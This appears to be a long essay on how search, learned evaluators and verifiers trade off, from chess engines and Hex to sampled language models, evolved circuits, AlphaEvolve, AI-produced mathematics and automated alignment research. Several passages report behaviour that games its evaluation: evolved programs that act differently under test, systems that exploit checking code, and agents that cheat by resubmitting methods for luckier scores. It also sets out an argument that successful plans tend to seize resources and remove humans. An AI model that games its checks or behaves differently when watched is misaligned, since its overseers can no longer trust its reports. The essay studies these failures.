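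*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, with one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. It examined around 4.8 million positions per move, compared with Stockfish's 4.2 billion.

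AlphaZero's network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game. Monte Carlo tree search uses these numbers to choose which moves to examine. It favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has rarely tried. Most legal moves get very little attention. This is close to forward pruning, except that the search can return to a neglected move later.

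The match doesn't isolate the effect of the evaluator, because the programs also differed in their search methods and hardware. AlphaZero's network needs far more arithmetic per position, and it ran on four chips designed for such networks. The result shows that positions per second is a poor measure of strength, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero did less computing.

Stockfish has since adopted its own learned evaluator, and it still searches quickly. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a computer-chess rating list gave Stockfish 3,652 points on 19 April 2026, compared with 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

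### Changing only the evaluator

Stockfish 15.1 allowed a cleaner test, because it could run with either a formula that experts had written or a small neural network. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) adjusted how many positions each version examined until it played as well as Leela did when searching 400 positions.

| Program and evaluator | Positions examined for equal strength |
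|---|---|
| Leela, large network | 400 |
| Stockfish, small network | 81,000 |
| Stockfish, experts' formula | 4,100,000 |

The two Stockfish versions share a search algorithm, so the evaluator accounts for nearly all of the fiftyfold difference between them. The small network is slower per position than the formula. The chess website Lichess estimated that an earlier version of Stockfish could examine 2.25 million positions with the network in the time it took to examine 4 million with the formula. At that rate, the version with the network would need roughly a thirtieth of the other version's time to play equally well.

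A better evaluator can also improve play more than a tenfold increase in search. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a program's network reached 3,251 points with 100,000 searches per move and about 3,114 with 10,000. A much smaller network, trained to imitate it, reached 2,873 with 100,000. The large network was therefore about 240 points stronger with a tenth of the searches, though each of its searches took more computation.

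This advantage persists when both sides have more time to search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) gave Leela a new network about the same size as its old one and played the two versions against each other. The new version was 112 rating points stronger at the fastest time control and 105 points stronger with four times as long. In a separate tournament with search switched off, the new network led by 278 points. The gap may be smaller with search because search made up for some of the old network's weaknesses, but draws between strong programs also compress rating differences.

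More search also helps, but with diminishing returns. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a relationship that Stockfish's developers measured, in which the gain in Elo points is 143 times the natural logarithm of the speed-up, so each doubling of speed adds about 99 points. In the 2026 self-play program, going from no search to 100,000 searches per move added 1,593 points, but the last tenfold increase added only 137.

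In chess, searching also makes a program's judgement more reliable. The 2023 experiments compared Leela's score for a position with its score after the move it recommended. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, the two scores differed by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions when Leela used its network without searching. With a search of 3,200 positions, that share fell to 0.03%. Deeper searches reach positions nearer the end of the game, which are often easier to judge. Deeper search may not help in the same way outside games, where predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go.

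### Playing without search

Researchers can also switch the search off and let the network choose a move directly. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 with its network alone. Search therefore added more than 2,000 points. But the network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which had a rating of 3,144 and searched using 176 graphics processors.

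Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made the same comparison for two chess programs. A network can choose a move without a deeper search either by picking the move to which it gives the highest probability, or by scoring the position after every legal move and choosing the move that leads to the best one.

| Program | Most probable move | Best-scoring next position | Search with 400 simulations |
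|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search improved both programs by more than 400 points. Even so, Leela's network, looking only one move ahead, came within 52 points of AlphaZero with its full search.

Ruoss and colleagues then trained their own networks to imitate Stockfish. Stockfish scored every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion training examples. The largest network had 270 million parameters and played whichever legal move it scored highest. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.3% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have succeeded by memorising them.

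The network was rated 2,299 in a tournament among programs, about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that had supplied its examples. It reached 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which has led many writers to say it plays at grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, doubt this label because online ratings run well above those from ordinary tournaments and nobody has tested such networks in slow games.

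The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all looked certain to win, it might switch plans each turn and make no progress. To prevent this, the researchers checked such positions with Stockfish and, if Stockfish also rated all the top moves as winning, played its choice. The complete player therefore used some search, but only in positions that were already won.

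*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a later network that matched the earlier one's results with about a thirtieth of the computation per move, mainly because it represents the board in a way that suits how chess pieces move. The paper also describes a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which Leela was losing but had built a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the opponent can't break through. The new network rated the position a probable draw without searching. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated it an easy win for itself. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to illustrate their network's strengths, so it is weak evidence of how often networks correctly judge positions that search gets wrong, but it does show that a huge search can fail to correct an evaluator's mistake.

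### Search results stored in a network

A network that plays without searching may still depend on an enormous amount of earlier search. AlphaGo Zero learned by repeating three steps:

1. In each position of a game against itself, the program ran a tree search guided by its current network and recorded how often the search tried each move.
2. Training adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to those of the search, and its predictions closer to the actual result of the game.
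3. The program used the improved network to guide its next searches.

The search usually chooses better moves than the network that guides it, so the network can keep learning from it. In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that is around 1.6 trillion simulations. The examples Ruoss and colleagues used took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish computing time. Stockfish's own network also learned from earlier searches, as *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains.

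Storing search results in a network lets every later decision reuse that computation, but the results help only if new situations resemble the old ones. A burglar who has opened a hundred of one owner's silent locks may notice that the owner likes simple patterns, and open the next lock in a few tries. If the owner sets the switches at random, that experience won't help the burglar open the next lock any faster.

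The method also needs reliable feedback. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because it had a perfect simulator of Go, and the rules determined who had won each one. For most plans in politics or business, nobody has such a simulator, and nobody can try the plan millions of times.

### Trading training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board. On a 9 × 9 board, he found that a player with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search per move.

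Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training. On reflection, he thought the measured trade-off between the two made sense, because a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions in all the positions a player might meet. Since training is done only once and search is repeated at every move, extra training uses less compute overall for a player that will make enough moves.

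His experiments are also unusual in changing the size of the search space while keeping the rules and the learning method the same. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Each cell can be black, white or empty, so the smallest board has at most $3^9$ (19,683) positions and the largest has at most $3^{81}$ (about $4 \times 10^{38}$), which is about $10^{34}$ times as many. The computation needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold with each step in board size, or roughly 118,000-fold over all six steps.

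The networks could avoid most of the growth in the search space because Hex has a lot of structure. The larger boards still didn't make them more powerful. With a fixed amount of training, they played further from perfection as the board grew. Larger boards left more room for skill, though, because the gap between random and perfect play widened by about 500 points with each increase in board size.

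Jones also found that a player with twice as much training computation as its opponent won roughly two thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number won. With two draws against one, each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two draws wins two thirds of the time. The result of a game might therefore depend on which player has the larger pool of strategies to pick from, but Jones warned that the similarity could be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar returns to training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. All these games have simple, exact rules, so the exchange rate may be very different for other kinds of planning.

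### Does training favour networks that search?

A network might also learn to search internally, without anyone programming it to. *Risks from Learned Optimization* argued in 2019 that training may favour this, because some tasks require very complicated behaviour and training tends to select simple ways of producing it. A short program that searches for good moves can replace an impossibly long list of what to do in every position. The worry is that the objective guiding the network's search might differ from the one its developers intended.

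The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* replies to this argument that a short program can still take a lot of computation to run. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, which would take absurdly long on all but very short lists. People write short programs to save their own time. But a neural network's size fixes how much computation it can do, and training adjusts the network's settings to make the best use of that computation. Any computation the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for recognising good ones directly.

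The essay accepts that internal search could still develop where there are few patterns to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. It also doesn't rule out goal-directed behaviour without search, such as a thermostat's.

In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that search doesn't have to mean listing candidates and scoring each one. He used the word for any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution. People solve hard problems mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies, and they directly evaluate very few complete solutions. The essay's author described that kind of reasoning as "not very search-like".

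Much of this dispute is about terminology. The essay makes a good case against expecting a network to examine thousands of candidates in a single pass, but a network could still learn a general way of solving problems that considers only a few candidates. That could be enough to raise the original worry about objectives. The essay offers no experiments, and neither side can settle by argument what trained networks do.

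### Looking for look-ahead inside networks

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of planning inside one of Leela's networks. They chose tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves, replaced parts of the network's internal activity with activity from a different position, and observed how its choice of move changed. Replacing the activity for the squares where later moves in the solution would land had unusually large effects, so the network was using information about future moves to choose its next one.

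Jenner et al. (2024) didn't test whether the chess network compares several lines of play, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers more than one line and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

A network can also find the right move but not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) investigates puzzles in which Leela's network favours the winning move in its middle layers but switches to another by the end. Miłosz and colleagues describe the replacement as usually safer and more positional, and report that changing the late layers' activity restored most of the suppressed wins. In such cases, habits learned in training override the network's look-ahead, so evidence that a network can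 plan is not enough to predict what it will do.

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. In 2019, DeepMind researchers trained a network to play it without giving it a search procedure. The network could run the same layers several times before each move, and it solved more puzzles when it had time for extra runs. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) later found internal representations of where such a network planned to push each box. When they altered these representations, the network changed its route.

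These experiments are fairly strong evidence that training can produce look-ahead in networks that nobody designed to search. But chess and Sokoban reward looking ahead more than most tasks do, and both take place in a small, fully visible world. The results don't show how common internal planning is in networks trained on other tasks, or whether it would work over months in a world the network understands imperfectly.

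### Sampling many answers from a language model

For language models, the simplest way to search more widely is to ask the same question many times. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of n answers is right. On a set of real software issues, one model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt per issue to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The model stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from drawing more answers.

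Coverage usually rises slowly because problems differ greatly in difficulty. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of fixing any given issue, 20 attempts would fix 97% of them. But 250 attempts left 44% unsolved, so there must be many issues that the model almost never fixes. An issue it fixes once in 1,000 attempts would have only about a 22% chance of being fixed within 250.

High coverage is useful only to someone who can tell which answer is right. Automatic tests decided whether the software fixes worked, but a developer with a new bug often has no complete set of tests. Brown and colleagues found that coverage rose above 95% on mathematical word problems with 10,000 answers. The usual ways of picking an answer, such as taking the most common one or using a reward model, stopped improving after a few hundred answers.

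Taking a model's most common answer fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose it gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time. With 100 samples, the right answer will almost certainly appear, but it will be more common than the wrong one less than a tenth of the time. With 1,000 samples, the right answer will practically never be the more common of the two.

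### Imperfect verifiers

Suppose a searcher keeps drawing answers until a verifier passes one. If each answer is right with probability p, and the verifier passes every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, the answer it passes is right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

The number of draws doesn't appear in this formula. More draws make it more likely that an answer will pass, but they don't make that answer more trustworthy.

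| Chance that a random answer is right | Verifier passes 1 wrong answer in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The rarer good answers are, the more accurate the verifier has to be. If only one plan in a trillion works, the verifier must wrongly pass fewer than about one bad plan in a trillion, or most of the plans it accepts will be bad, however many the searcher generates. This assumes that the verifier's mistakes are random. If the searcher learns to exploit them, as in the experiments on reward models, the results will be worse.

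Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this argument about programming in 2024. They tested models on problems whose standard tests miss some errors, then checked the passing programs with more thorough tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first tests but were wrong. A weak enough model would therefore never match the accuracy a strong model achieves in a single attempt, however many times it was resampled. If a wrong program does some harm, the best number of attempts can be below ten.

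The comparison isolates the effect of incomplete tests on short, self-contained programs. Tests for a long-term plan would usually be much less complete, and some of the plan's failures might be impossible to undo.

### Training compared with sampling

A developer can also use the verifier during training, by rewarding a model for right answers. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this kind of training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were right more often on the first try, but when each model had many tries, often hundreds, the original models solved more problems at least once. Training mostly made the models better at choosing among solutions they could already produce, and it made some of the rarer solutions less likely.

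Miłosz and colleagues found something similar in chess. They trained one of Leela's networks further by having it play against itself without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, mostly because it learned to prefer winning moves that it had ranked second or third. It recovered none of the solutions that the original network had given a probability below about 5%. This kind of training can reinforce a move only if the network sometimes plays it.

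Both results leave open whether training can teach a model something new. Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that longer training on more varied tasks let a model solve some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. AlphaGo Zero also started from random play and became far stronger than any human. It had a tree search that found better moves than its network would have chosen, and an exact record of who won.

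Training on a narrow test can even make a model worse overall. When Miłosz and colleagues trained another copy of the network on puzzles alone, it improved more on puzzles than any other version but lost about 260 points of playing strength. A planner trained on short problems with known answers might likewise get better at those problems without getting better at planning.

### When checking is easier than generating

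Sampling is most useful when a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. Yuda Song and colleagues (2024) measured this gap by having language models score their own answers and keep the best ones. The gap tended to grow with the computation used in a model's original training. But the models gained little on factual questions, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either.

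Several weak verifiers can be better than one if they make different mistakes. Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025) combined many reward models and language-model judges, giving more weight to those they estimated to be more accurate. Choosing among repeated answers in this way raised an ordinary language model's performance to about that of a model OpenAI had trained specially for reasoning. The generator stayed the same, so the gain came from sampling and better judgement. But the method can't correct a mistake all the verifiers share, and the researchers could measure its success only because their questions had known answers.

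## Search systems observed at work

Most controlled comparisons use games or questions with known answers. The cases people cite in arguments about AI risk are more often single systems at work, which nobody reran with a smaller search space or a worse evaluator. Such a case can establish that a search can produce a certain result, but usually not how often it does so or how much the result depended on the number of candidates.

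### Circuits that used their surroundings

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used evolutionary search to configure a chip whose internal connections software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set up 100 cells in a corner of the chip, so there were $2^{1800}$ possible candidates, a 542-digit number.

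Thompson's search examined very few of the possible candidates. McDaniel's slides, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, give a population of 50. The best candidate survived each generation unchanged, and the other 49 were offspring in which mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits. The article *Evolvable hardware* reports a run of about 3,500 generations, so Thompson measured at most about 175,000 candidates.

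He scored each candidate by loading it onto the real chip and measuring its output. The chip's cells react within billionths of a second, but even the faster tone repeats only 10,000 times a second. The chip ran without a clock, so an engineer would normally have added parts to keep time, but the final circuit had none. It also depended on a few cells with no connecting path to the rest. Holding those cells at a constant value made the circuit work worse, so they must have affected the others through some physical effect that a circuit diagram doesn't show.

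A simulation of ideal logic cells would have had the same $2^{1800}$ candidates, but the unconnected cells would have made no difference in it. The search could use those cells because it evaluated candidates by physical measurement, not because the space was larger.

A few years later, Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described a search meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. One circuit it evolved was a radio that picked up waves from nearby computers and passed them on. According to Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), the researchers found after exhaustive testing that a long track on the circuit board had worked as the antenna. Bird guessed that one sudden mutation had made reception possible.

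According to the experiment's abstract on FoAM's *Adaptive machines* page, a simulation would have great difficulty producing a new kind of sensor in this way. The parts must be sensitive to many influences and have no fixed role, but a simulator contains only the influences its programmers thought to include.

Thompson's circuit did the job he wanted by unfamiliar means, while the radio only seemed to do its job and would have failed in a room without computers. Both are solid evidence that a simple search can find something outside its designers' model of the problem, even after trying only a tiny fraction of the candidates.

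### High scores for the wrong result

Joel Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of similar surprises in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, a search for a way to brake landing aircraft gently produced a solution that applied an enormous force. The force overflowed the simulator's arithmetic, so the simulator recorded almost none. In another, a program meant to repair a faulty sorting routine made it return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order.

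Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs, wanted to stop mutations from making the programs copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed the ones that had sped up. Programs soon evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received the test's inputs and copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

These cases support Bostrom's warning that a search may meet its criterion in a way nobody intended. The searcher doesn't have to be intelligent, since random variation and a flawed score were enough. The cases can't show how common the problem is, because contributors sent in their most surprising stories and nobody counted the uneventful runs. Some exploits may also be missing, since researchers could report only those they noticed. A set of anecdotes can't support the collection's suggestion that such surprises may be a universal property of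 complex evolving systems.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Mutations in these experiments were random. In 2023, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, replaced random mutation with a language model. Their system, FunSearch, and its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, both come from Google DeepMind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the method to encryption software, describes the loop:

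1. A person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator.
2. The system picks programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model writes a modified program.
4. The system compiles the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. The best working programs go into the database, from which the system draws its next prompts.

To keep the programs from all becoming alike, the system may divide them into separate populations, called islands, or reserve places for programs of different lengths and complexity.

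FunSearch's best-known result is on the cap set problem, the problem of finding the largest set of points in a grid such that no three lie on a line. The grid has three positions along each dimension, so with eight dimensions it has $3^8$ = 6,561 points. The number of possible sets of points has 1,976 digits. FunSearch found a valid set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record.

FunSearch searched for a short program that gave every point a priority, rather than searching among those sets directly. A fixed routine then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. As *Materials science in the era of large language models* explains, the evaluator only had to check whether the resulting set was valid and how large it was. Short programs tend to produce sets with regular patterns, and the best sets apparently have such patterns, so this search space left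 out most of the bad candidates.

FunSearch drew millions of samples from its language model. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which used stronger language models that could rewrite whole files, needed only thousands. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method, known since 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve did more with far fewer candidates, but the two systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why. In a few controlled tests on two tasks, DeepMind found that results got worse when the system kept prompting with the first program instead of its best ones, and when a smaller language model wrote all the candidates.

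The number of candidates depends on what one counts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a system, tried on 67 problems, that often evolved programs which themselves searched for mathematical constructions. One call to the language model could then lead to millions of tests of constructions, each needing little compute, so thousands of programs may have tested billions of constructions.

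People also contributed work outside the loop. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that these experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions. Terence Tao, who worked on the 67 problems, wrote that the system was extremely good at finding exploits in the checking code, such as degenerate solutions that lenient scoring accepted. Each time, someone had to notice the exploit and fix the code.

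Other groups have built similar systems, including OpenEvolve and EvoX, which *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces an open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, though the comparison did not use matched computing budgets. The system also beat two open-source rivals on six of nine problems with the same budget. The second comparison is better evidence that how a system organises its search matters, because no system could win by drawing more candidates.

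### The mathematics of 2026

The largest body of results comes from mathematics, where language models now write complete proofs. One early success of 2026 was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when certain polynomial functions can be reversed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's model Fable had found it. Andrew Blumberg, another mathematician, was unimpressed, remarking in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that there are a lot of polynomials and that checking them all is hard for people but not for machines.

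Nobody can check every candidate, because there are infinitely many, and we can't tell from Fable's counterexample how many it tried. But if Blumberg is right that AI succeeds mainly by trying a great many candidates, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of its results, because a program can often test a proposed counterexample directly. Even a large share would still be indirect evidence, because a model can find a counterexample by reasoning or try thousands of approaches before it finds a proof.

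OpenAI released the largest set of results on 6 October, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions or partial results for 372 groups of problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that the model used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. The prompt told the model to solve each problem even if it was open. At least one result can't have come from testing examples one at a time, because it proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely linked to the prime numbers, has no zeros in a region that contains infinitely many points.

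The 9.3% found by dividing 372 by 4,000 isn't quite a success rate. Some of the results are partial, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as the ones OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve, though Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), thinks it should. Without a list of the failures, no one can tell what the solved problems have in common or estimate the model's chances of solving a new one.

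Trying 4,000 problems is also a search. Keeping only the successes works for someone who wants impressive theorems, but not for someone who needs a particular problem solved.

### Proofs with and without a checker

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. When OpenAI released the manuscripts, 127 of the 372 results had a Lean proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). In late November, Infobae reported that, according to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results had one.

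OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Mowshowitz notes that the withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. Three papers are a small sample, but we would expect this if the model sometimes produces convincing but wrong arguments and Lean catches them.

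Proof checking doesn't establish whether a theorem matters. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and found only seven relevant, as Infobae reports in *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one of the 30 had a Lean proof.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis worked out with Claude. It shows how far a good verifier can take people beyond their own judgement. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, others soon confirmed that the proof's code passed Lean's check, while leading mathematicians were only starting to understand the argument. The code was so disorganised that people soon cut it to 300,000 lines, and then to 76,000. Few other fields have a verifier that can reliably accept a solution nobody yet understands.

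### How many candidates a model considers

The amount of text a model writes puts a rough limit on how many complete proofs it could have tried. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten major problems by an early version of its model Astra. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that the text the model generated to find them would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. At a generous million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per dollar, that is an average of 200 million tokens per problem. If a complete proof takes at least 10,000 tokens, the model wrote out at most 20,000 proofs per problem on average.

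Choosing the best of 20,000 candidates provides about 14 bits of optimisation power. If a proof of 10,000 tokens contains even 100 points where the model must choose correctly between two options, choosing at random would succeed once in $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, tries. Nearly all the selection must therefore have come from the model favouring promising steps as it wrote, and from testing and dropping ideas before they became complete proofs.

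This doesn't show how many ideas the model considered. A model can mention and reject an approach in a sentence, and it may compare several without writing any of them down. Researchers have found traces of more than one line of play inside a chess network, but nobody has published such a study of the model behind these proofs. For the October release, OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The average of three hours also excludes the computing the model used on problems it didn't solve.

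The amount of computing used to reach a success can also vary enormously. A month before the October release, the model spent 88 hours on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI had put millions of dollars' worth of computing into that and other famous problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said of the ten results in August that the company had tried other major problems without success, but hadn't spent much on each.

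In games, researchers can at least count the attempts a model makes in the outside world. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games whose rules the player has to discover by acting. R&D World reports that in one run, the released GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and about half as many on average. The organisers, ARC Prize, had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it won. They write in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that this is still true of brute-force methods, but that leading models generally play efficiently once they have worked out the rules.

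Astra's results are good evidence that it doesn't win by trying random actions until something works. But the run used a lot of computing power, and Astra may have considered many possible actions for each one it took.

### Alignment research with a score

AI companies hope that AI systems will do research on making AI safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the idea on ten faults that researchers can already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (giving up the truth to agree with the user). For each fault, five AI agents worked for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed training methods and used each one on a small language model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests. The agents could see one another's scores and code.

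The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method got zero if it left even one test unimproved. This made it harder to do well by exploiting a weakness in a single test. When the agents had only one test to optimise, their gains didn't carry over to other tests. When they had several, the top method for each fault also improved a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times as large.

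Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, at a cost of about $4 an hour per agent, compared with $150 per researcher. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans couldn't see a score and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison shows more about what a cheap search with reliable feedback can do than about who has better ideas.

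The teams that tried a broader range of methods did no better, and scores kept rising while the agents' methods became slightly more alike. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, test scores were as good or better. In separate simulated conversations, the novel method did much better at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing sycophancy.

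Some agents also exploited noise in the scores, which is the weakness that the optimiser's curse predicts. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. This can raise the top score substantially. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores contain normally distributed noise, the top score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The unseen test guards against this, because a lucky score on one set of tests doesn't make a model do better on another.

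All of this depends on someone having built the tests. Chen and colleagues warn that where a fault is new or very rare, the agents have no score to improve. Some faults might also appear only after days of work, in which case a team would have time for only a few attempts.

### Judging proposals without a score

Much safety research has no usable score, so someone has to judge which ideas are worth trying. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals written by six language models with papers that people in the same fields published later. The models proposed much the same tasks and methods as people, but rarely the same concrete approaches. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

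When the models went beyond what people were doing, they mostly found weaker ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked. This is the opposite of what one would expect if reaching more of the space were valuable in itself. However, experts may undervalue unfamiliar ideas, and a good review doesn't prove that a project would succeed.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can recognise a good proposal. They asked experienced researchers to rate proposals for AI safety experiments, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their ratings. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the ratings were far apart. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred proposal about 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to the 50% expected from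 guessing.

With only 92 pairs, guessing would often score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* doubted that a model could form a considered opinion under these conditions. The human judges, unlike the models, had also been able to discuss the proposals. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Skill at carrying out tasks doesn't seem to guarantee what these experts consider good judgement about research.

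Making up for a weak judge takes far more candidates. Suppose the quality of proposals and the judges' errors are both normally distributed. If one judge ranks 77% of random pairs correctly and chooses from 100 proposals, a judge that ranks 60% correctly would have to choose from about a billion to find one as good on average.

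## Arguments that most plans or minds in a large space are dangerous

When nobody can judge candidates well, the outcome of a search depends largely on what the generator tends to produce. Some of the best-known arguments for AI risk are about this tendency. According to these arguments, most plans that could achieve something very difficult would kill people along the way, or most possible minds have goals incompatible with humanity's survival, and developers will probably end up with such a plan or mind.

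### A random plan that works

Rob Bensinger stated the argument about plans most directly, in the 2023 essay from MIRI. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write in some formal language, weighted by length. We know only that it would achieve some extremely ambitious goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain in software). Bensinger thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

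His argument has four premises:

- A task this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could also do many other dangerous things.
- A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. Such steps help with almost any goal, so writers on AI risk call them convergent instrumental strategies.
- People's bodies, food, water and air are resources. People are also a threat, because they could build a rival AI.
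- Current machine learning is on track to produce things that resemble random plans more than they resemble the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses.

Bensinger thinks the danger comes from the task itself, because the steps that make success likely are the harmful ones. A plan can therefore be dangerous even if whatever produced it doesn't hate people, or isn't an agent at all.

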